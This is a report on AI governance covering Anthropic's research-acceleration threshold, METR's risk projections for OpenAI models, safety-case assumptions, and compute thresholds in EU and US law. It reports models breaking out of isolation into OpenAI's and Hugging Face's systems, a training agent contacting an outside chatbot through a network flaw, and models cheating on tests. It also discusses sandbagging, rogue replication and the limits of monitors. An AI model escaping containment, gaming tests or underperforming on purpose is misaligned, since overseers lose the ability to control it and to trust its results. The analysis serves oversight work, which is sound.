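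Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner observes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The material they could not share included forecasts of how future models would score. METR saw some of these forecasts, but it finished its work before Anthropic announced the decision, so its assessment is not a review of that decision.

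Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster research could worsen the danger the threshold addresses. But the redactions also mean that readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

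Secrecy does less harm when a company announces that it has met a threshold than when it says it has not. An error in Anthropic's November announcement would probably lead to some unnecessary safety work. In August, however, the company told the public that acceleration was below a factor of 2, and had that been wrong, it would have been working without the measures it had planned for this level of risk. The August statement therefore needed outside review more, and METR found that the public version understated how close the company was to the threshold.

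Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to judge without publishing its research methods. It could state the probability it gives to doubled progress by a certain date. It could also publish its forecasts for a model after releasing the model, when they would be less useful to competitors. Outsiders could then learn over time whether the company tends to expect too much or too little.

### What the decision requires

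Under the policy, Anthropic plans to fund and complete "moonshot" research projects at this threshold, aimed at protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or the AI systems themselves. It will carry out systematic alignment assessments, including examination of its models' internal workings. It will also get better at attacking its own safeguards, until it finds more weaknesses than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes do.

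According to a footnote, this list summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, and adds none. One of those documents is Anthropic's safety roadmap, whose goals the company does not treat as hard commitments. The determination sets no deadline for finishing the work. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

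The reporting duties are firmer. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss which thresholds it believes it has crossed and whether it is meeting the standards it recommends for them. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. A forecast about models Anthropic has not yet built does not start the 30-day period for analysing riskier models in internal use.

It is less clear whether the next report must go through outside review. The policy's list of plans for this threshold includes review by at least one expert and disinterested outside party. But its section on external reviews requires them only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold but didn't name any model that had crossed it, so the next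 report could be exempt under a literal reading of the policy.

The better reading is that the review is required, because the policy states that the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of highly capable models. Anthropic could remove the doubt by committing to a review now. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that helps oversee the company, can also request one. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. If a full review takes place, the reviewers will receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, so they could examine any forecasts in the report.

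The determination does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The company has committed to delaying development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has built or will imminently build a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon do so. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then delay development until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

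Both commitments therefore require Anthropic to know a great deal about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. If it cannot tell how close OpenAI is, it has no clear evidence of a lead and no duty to wait. The policy thus lets Anthropic proceed when it is uncertain about competitors, while also letting it act early on its expectations about itself. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases, and the delay to its next training run that it announced at the end of November went beyond what the determination alone required.

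The determination also does not bind Anthropic to the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. At this threshold, those include security that could stop attackers backed by the most capable states, and controls that would prevent even the chief executive from misusing the models. The company says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

Since meeting the threshold mainly requires Anthropic to report on its risks and carry out work it had already planned, a false alarm would be a fairly small burden. Anthropic could therefore reasonably act on a lower probability than "expect" implies. The policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. An earlier threshold that applied whenever doubled progress was plausible would have given the company a reason to start this work by August.

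## Assumptions about future capability inside safety cases

A developer builds a safety case around a model it can already test, but people rely on the case for months. During that time, users find better ways to use the model, and the developer may train a stronger one. Most safety cases therefore depend on assumptions about capabilities that nobody has measured yet, even when they are written entirely in the present tense.

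### The parts of a safety case

Safety engineers divide a safety case into claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template on hacking. The template's main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it, that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

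A safety case's context specifies which system the case covers, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts applying a system to real-world tasks as deployment, so a case can also cover a model that only the developer's staff use.

| Part | Example in a hacking case | Where growth comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives attackers no significant help | The claim has no end date |
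| Argument | A model that fails simplified hacking tasks would fail at real attacks | Users may find a different route to the same result |
| Evidence | Scores on hacking tests | Testers had only the tools of that month |
| Context | Customers use the model through the developer's servers | A thief could run it anywhere and retrain it |
| Assumption | Better tools will add little before the next review | This is a forecast of growth |

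Capability growth matters most for the template's claim about new kinds of attack. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the template supports this claim with evidence but no argument. In the missing argument, a developer would have to explain why a model's failure on today's tests rules out attacks that nobody has devised yet.

### What an inability argument needs besides test scores

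The simplest safety case is the inability argument, that the model cannot do X and so cannot cause harm Y. It relies on the permissive assumption that the model is no more capable than the tests showed.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that anyone who infers safety from a current model's low test scores assumes that the testers thought of every route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real-world tasks they represent, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

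These assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. For misuse, testers only have to get as much out of the model as criminals would, and the developer can give the testers an advantage, such as a version without safety training. A model acting on its own might find methods that no person would think of, so testers would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, even if it was underperforming on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers had done this.

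A developer also has to assume that new tools and fine-tuning will add little to a model's capabilities after the tests. If it wants the conclusion to cover its next models, it must also assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, early enough for tests to catch them. It must further assume that it can track everything that makes models better, including data and algorithms as well as computation, and use that information to forecast capabilities accurately. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators had no track record of such forecasts, and may not have many generations of models in which to build one before the models become dangerous.

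They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They also propose that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They acknowledge that several of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the second proposal would halt such development immediately. Someone who thinks a halt would sacrifice too much can still support the first proposal, because publishing a list takes little work and lets outsiders see which assumption to check when something goes wrong.

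### METR's six-month projection

METR's 2025 evaluations of two OpenAI models show how an inability argument can cover models that do not exist yet. When it tested GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to a catastrophic loss of control. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. Under this definition, OpenAI could find out whether a new model was covered only by building and measuring it. METR acknowledged this circularity in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and limited its new conclusion to six months instead.

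The report considers two dangers. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI gets the resources it needs to run independently of people and avoids being shut down.

METR's main measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR staff estimated how long each of 170 tasks, mostly in software, would take a skilled person, then had the model attempt them. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

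METR then projected the horizon forward in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and of plausible starting points.
2. It moved each starting point 60 days into the past, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results.

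This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To get there from the central estimate, the horizon would have to double about every three months, counting the 60-day head start. METR had previously found doubling times of seven months over the long run and four months more recently. It believed most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and judged that level too low for either danger.

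The judgement about 20 hours depends on a separate argument. A programmer working ten times as fast has only a tenth of the original time for each job. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the programmer has to check and correct it within that tenth, and METR thought that careful checking would take longer in at least some areas. METR had also found that models do worse in practice than on tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The checking argument is sound as long as people do the checking, but it would be much weaker for a company that let AI review most of its own code.

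A horizon below 20 hours is also a weaker form of inability than it sounds. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, a simple curve that fits both points is

P(success) = h / (h + t)

With a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, a model would succeed at about 40% of 20-hour tasks. By the same formula, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would succeed at about 12%, and it failed all ten of its attempts at two tasks at least that long. A 40% success rate would seriously handicap an AI that had to evade the police for months, but it would matter much less for an AI that could run many copies of itself and keep the best result.

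### What OpenAI had to confirm

Test scores could not settle everything METR needed to know, so METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, as it had for GPT-5.

| What METR had to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | Nobody had suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model had not become much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its abilities matched the trend expected from effective compute |
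| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted them, and had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no easy chance to sabotage safety or security work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and some human oversight covered security-critical functions |
| The 20-hour ceiling was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about it |

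METR took these answers as true for its assessment without verifying them. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. This did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight. Only the last answer directly concerns future growth, and outsiders cannot see it. METR had at least chosen the 60-day head start before OpenAI told it anything, so OpenAI could not have influenced that figure.

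Whether the worst case stayed under the ceiling depended on how METR scored the tests as well as on the assumed growth rate. Leaving out seven flawed tasks raised the measured horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. If the worst case rose in proportion, it would be about 17 hours, still under the ceiling. If METR had also counted runs in which the model cheated as successes, the measured horizon would have been 5 hours 15 minutes and the worst case about 26 hours, which is over the ceiling. METR had good reason to mark cheating as failure. It also looked for flaws only in failed runs, so leaving out the flawed tasks biased the measured horizon upward.

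### After the projection

METR's conclusion depended mainly on the condition that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation would break the trend. Its later analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss put a break in February 2026, about three months into the six-month period. Two broader indices of capability showed no such break, so this is not evidence that OpenAI's models passed the 20-hour ceiling. But anyone relying on the conclusion that spring could not have known there was a reason to doubt its main condition, because OpenAI did not publish the data until November.

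The six months ended in May 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its next evaluation report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26 June, though METR had done other risk assessment work in February and March. In July, during a test of hacking skills inside OpenAI, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After that, it would have been hard to defend an argument that OpenAI's models lacked the skills to cause serious trouble, even though the incident was not rogue replication.

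In November 2026, Cotra made a rough guess of a tenfold boost to the labour of Anthropic's researchers. In its 2025 report, METR had thought a speed-up of about that size unlikely within six months. Cotra's guess is for a different company and twelve months after the report, so it does not show that the report was wrong, but it shows why the report needed an end date.

METR now proposes to measure directly how much AI is accelerating a developer's progress, and to ask whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught. The second question matters most when the agents may be capable of serious harm, because the developer can then no longer rely on an inability argument, which holds that they are not. OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity when Astra met its Critical threshold.

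### Confidence and defeaters

A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a safety case if it proved correct. An example is "The testers never fine-tuned the model on hacking tasks," which somebody can investigate by fine-tuning the model and seeing what happens, whereas "The testers may have missed something" is too vague to investigate.

Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders to find such doubts, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The developer then prioritizes the doubts by how much each could lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve.

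They also tried to quantify their confidence in a small piece of the hacking case, which had seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since multiplying seven probabilities of 99.3% gives 95.2%. Adding the seven 0.7% chances of error gives almost the same answer, and this method doesn't overstate confidence even if the components tend to fail together. With only 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole piece falls to 70% by multiplication and 65% by addition.

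Few assumptions about AI progress could meet such a standard. A forecaster would need about 430 comparable forecasts in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a forecasting method fails less than 0.7% of the time. METR had been making projections for about eight months when it wrote its November report.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But arguments about AI often share an assumption. If all of them depend on the assumption that testers drew out the model's full ability, and the developer is 95% confident in that assumption, the arguments' combined confidence cannot exceed 95%, however many the developer adds.

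To supply the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts estimates a quantity over several rounds, with language models as the panel. Other people can rerun this process, which they can't do with one engineer's hunch. The estimates may still be inaccurate, because models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes. Their training data also stops at some date, which is a particular handicap when estimating how fast AI is improving now. The paper concludes that credible numbers are very hard to get, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case.

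### Keeping a case up to date

Much of the work on AI safety cases follows a framework that Clymer and colleagues published in 2024. In it, developers justify their assumptions about deployment in a separate step, and each safety case covers a limited "deployment window". Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think a safety case should instead begin with the system's development and continue until its retirement. Aircraft engineers, for example, test engines by firing birds into them, but they trust an engine mainly because of the careful decisions they made while designing it.

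A developer that alters training to limit what a model learns about weapons has a reason besides test scores to expect low ability, so it would depend less on guesses about growth. Limiting a safety case to a deployment window still has an advantage, because the window has an end date. Engineers have long complained that safety cases are neglected once written, and this can easily happen to one meant to last for a system's whole life. A developer can avoid this by keeping one case throughout and giving each assumption about capability its own review date.

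In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI described how it uses alignment, isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring to manage risk from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company will halt training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

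OpenAI changes the balance between these safeguards as a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. Staff then use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment tests, automatic filters and monitoring.

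Isolation still relies on a form of inability argument, because it works only if the model cannot break out. After the July incident, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with three layers of isolation, and it continues to have teams of its strongest models try to break through them. These are good tests of what current models can do, but a model still in training may become stronger than any of the models that tested its isolation.

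OpenAI uses monitoring as a backup. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that alone would have saved little time because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Detecting internet access now also stops the job automatically, which is the more useful change.

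Monitoring data can also update a safety case. Before staff use a new model outside isolation, OpenAI replays records of past work with its coding tool to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use. Bad news from these sources should count for more than good news, because a single escape refutes the claim that a model cannot escape, while months without an alert are only weak evidence about the next model. The strength of that evidence also depends on how reliably the monitor detects problems. The monitor METR used to look for deliberate underperformance had caught 79% of artificial examples.

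### When an assumption needs a probability

An expiry date on an assumption implies a probability that the assumption will fail, even if the developer never calculates it. If a developer will tolerate a 5% chance that an assumption fails before its next review, a six-month expiry date is short enough only if the chance of failure is below about 0.85% a month. If faster progress doubles that monthly chance, the developer has to review the assumption after three months to keep the overall chance at about 5%.

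Some assumptions, such as how fast customers will find better ways of prompting a model that the developer can still retest or withdraw, need only an expiry date. An estimate of that rate can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, and the developer can replace it with a measurement at the next test. Most of the engineers who use the safety case need to know only when it expires.

A date gives much less protection against a failure that is sudden or cannot be undone, such as an escape or the theft of a model with dangerous abilities. For such failures, the developer should also give a probability. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and METR wrote that it could not rule out a break in the trend. A reader can't tell from either warning whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

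The difference can decide whether a case is good enough. By construction, METR's projection had a 2.5% chance of being exceeded if the trend held. Suppose there was also a 10% chance of a break within six months, and that half of all breaks would carry a model past the projected worst case. The total chance of passing it would be

0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.25%

More than two thirds of the 7% chance of being wrong comes from the possibility METR left out of its calculation. A 7% chance may be acceptable if lacking needed safeguards is nine times as bad as having unnecessary ones, because the cut-off is then 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1% and the safety case fails.

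When an assurance depends on a fact that the developer controls, an evaluator should ask the developer to promise to report any change. For example, OpenAI told METR that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work. OpenAI could have started relying on it the following week, and no one could have anticipated that decision from a forecast of AI progress.

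## Compute thresholds in law

Regulators cannot examine every AI model closely, so they have to decide which ones need attention before anyone has tested what the models can do. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have used compute thresholds to make that decision.

### How a FLOP count stands in for capability

Developers have mostly made language models more capable by making them larger and training them on more text, and both take more computation. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

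training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta disclosed that its model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but less than half of the 10^26 in the American state laws.

Developers can also estimate computation from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the time they ran. The result can differ from the formula's. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an official example in which a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the formula, a model that small would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Such gaps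 can arise when the chips also do work that the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to train the smaller one. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses both methods and the need for a standard method.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an "imperfect proxy" for capability. The Commission uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also set a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. There are exceptions, such as a model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also qualify if its abilities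 are unusually broad.

### The EU and American thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
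| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP goes back to President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above that threshold, or above 10^23 FLOP if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the 10^26 figure that September and New York followed in December.

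Both states also set a revenue threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, sets the same threshold. A start-up with revenue below it that trained a very large model would therefore have fewer duties than an established company above it with an identical model.

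The EU can impose the heaviest penalties. According to the European Commission's page on its enforcement powers, the Commission can demand access to a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions.

### A presumption that developers can rebut

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is a planning assumption, because officials treat the model as highly capable until someone shows that it should be an exception, without first having to establish its capabilities.

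Under Article 52, a developer notifying the Commission of a model over the threshold may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The developer has to supply the evidence, which makes sense because it knows far more about the model than the Commission does.

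Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission, which can still designate a model as having systemic risk if it shows that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. This more permissive part of the Act has had less attention. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document had de-prioritised work on the criteria for designating such models.

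In California and New York, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so developers cannot rebut it. The definition covers a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but excludes a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25. This is cruder than the EU's approach but easier to apply. It places little burden on developers of harmless models, since the duties are mainly to publish and report. The bigger problem is that neither law lets officials individually designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

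### Notifying before the threshold is reached

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or of when "it becomes known that it will be met", so the developer's own expectation can start the two-week period. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that developers plan training carefully and allocate computing resources in advance.

If a developer reserves 16,000 chips for a 70-day training run, and each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, the run will use about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP and pass 10^25 on day 19. If the duty to notify arose only when training crossed that threshold, the notice would be due around day 32. But if the developer settled the plan two months before the run, the notice is due more than six weeks before training begins, so the Commission learns of the model about 11 weeks earlier.

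This resembles the word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but the forecast is much easier. Anthropic had to predict how fast its future models would improve. A developer notifying the Commission only has to predict how much computation it will use, which is largely its own decision. The harder question of what the model will be able to do is left to the presumption. (The EU's Code of Practice separately asks developers for timelines of future capabilities.)

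The word "known" is the weak point, because a company could delay the date on which it officially knows by keeping its plans tentative or saying that it might stop a run early. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies* includes a proposal to require notification when a developer commits resources to pretraining. That would be better, because an inspector can check the date of a contract for chips. New York's law instead covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computation to cross the threshold.

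### Why a fixed number drifts

A fixed threshold assumes that a given amount of computation will keep producing about the same level of ability, but better algorithms reduce the computation needed. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP will take one-ninth as much two years later, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Shah and colleagues cite a similar rate.

Shah and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used 10^24 FLOP will pass 10^25 in about 20 months, even if its models remain well behind the best.

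A legislature that wants to keep its compute threshold up to date must therefore decide what the threshold is for. The table shows how a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to change to serve each purpose.

| Years later | To catch the same level of ability | To stay level with the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
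| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After two years the two answers differ by a factor of 144, and faster progress would widen the gap. In the example in Anthropic's policy, doubled progress means that algorithms become 27 times as efficient in one year, so the figure in the left-hand column would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 after one year instead of three.

The AI Act supports both purposes. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which on its own would suggest lowering it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests raising it. In practice, most of the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany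 wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies.

Raising the threshold is reasonable if the risk comes mainly from abilities that no earlier model had. It is harder to justify for a danger such as help with biological weapons. A model that could give such help in 2025 could still give it in 2027, even if better models exist, although society may have built better defences by then.

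### How many models are over the line

Forecasters estimated in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% confidence intervals). They expected each year to add more models than the last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Steady growth between those points would give roughly 45 to 95 by late 2028, which is compatible with the forecasters' range.

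The count so far is broadly in line with the forecasts. Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. To reach the forecast range, developers would have to add between about 20 and 80 a year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. Even 20 in six months would be 40 a year, and at that pace the total would reach about 170 by the end of 2028. These counts are rough because many developers do not disclose how much computation they use, so outsiders have to estimate it.

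More models mean more work for the regulator. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. If the forecast is right, there will be between three and nine models per staff member by the end of 2028. Many will be old or closely related, so the staff would not have to study each one from scratch, but they could easily spend too much time on models no longer near the frontier.

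One alternative is a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The same forecasters expected this to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. It would keep the workload manageable, but a developer could not be sure of its duties without knowing about its competitors' secret training runs. It would also exempt increasingly capable models as the largest runs grew. If the largest run were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would be exempt, and so would any newer, far more capable model trained with the same amount of computation.

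### A cheap filter and what it misses

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the thresholds as a way to identify models of potential concern, which regulators can then examine more closely. In their view, regulators should not rely on a threshold alone to judge how dangerous a model is or which safeguards it needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as a practical measure because it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Capability tests have these advantages to a lesser degree, since they require a model that is at least partly trained and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

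The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds like these to work well. Smaller models often outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model with better data or access to tools without much more training.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, illustrates the problem. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of Llama's total and a third of the EU threshold. The EU's presumption therefore covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama on most benchmarks.

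Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a filter does not have to be perfect if a second check corrects its errors. This is a good reply for false alarms, because a developer can rebut the presumption or show through testing that its model is safe. It is less convincing for models the threshold misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, but the American states have no equivalent check.

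Which compute to count is also contentious. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to include. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because remeasuring after later changes would be impractical. New York's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This now looks like the better choice because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training.

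In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that training compute thresholds lose much of their value if developers improve results by using more computation when a model runs. No method of counting training compute would include this extra computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If a model of that size first writes 99,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

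Some run-time computation does count toward the legal total. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each problem, and a law that counts this stage of training includes those attempts. But when a customer pays for longer reasoning after release, that computation isn't counted. Lawmakers would struggle to include it, because the developer can't know before training how much computation customers will use. The practical answer is to test models with generous amounts of run-time computation. This protects the public only if the model is tested, so it helps least with models below the threshold.

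Using a compute threshold as a filter is therefore easiest to justify for the largest developers' new models, which are likely to exceed any sensible threshold. It is much less safe for a regulator to assume that the same threshold will identify every dangerous model.

### Who can change the figures

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

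The Commission planned to brief member states on the threshold in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among that year's priorities. But by April, Bertuzzi reported, the Commission had not committed to an update. Amendments to the Act, which the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) dates to 29 May, changed many deadlines, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the 10^25 threshold.

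In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The National Law Review reports that the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend updates. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with the department's recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first recommendations are due by January 2027. This process keeps elected lawmakers in control of who has to comply, but it makes updates slower. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, then each year the legislature takes to act cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third, while the threshold stays the same.

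New York will take longer. A new office in its Department of Financial Services must publish a report each year from January 2028, including any recommended updates to the law. The office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting requirements, but the Act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 figure. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by the same 3x a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would take about 10^24 by the time of the office's first report.

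None of the three statutory figures appears to have changed by December 2026. The only official figure that has changed is the Commission's figure for general-purpose models, which it raised to 10^23 in 2025, between its public consultation and the final guidelines. The Commission had decided that several smaller models among its examples, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, did not represent what the Act should cover. It could raise the figure without a delegated act because the guidelines are not binding.

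## Company dates and targets: which are predictions

Compute thresholds require developers to forecast their own use of chips. Developers also publish dates for future AI capabilities, which they control much less than their chip use. Some of these dates are predictions, some are targets, and others are planning dates, meaning planning assumptions about timing.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

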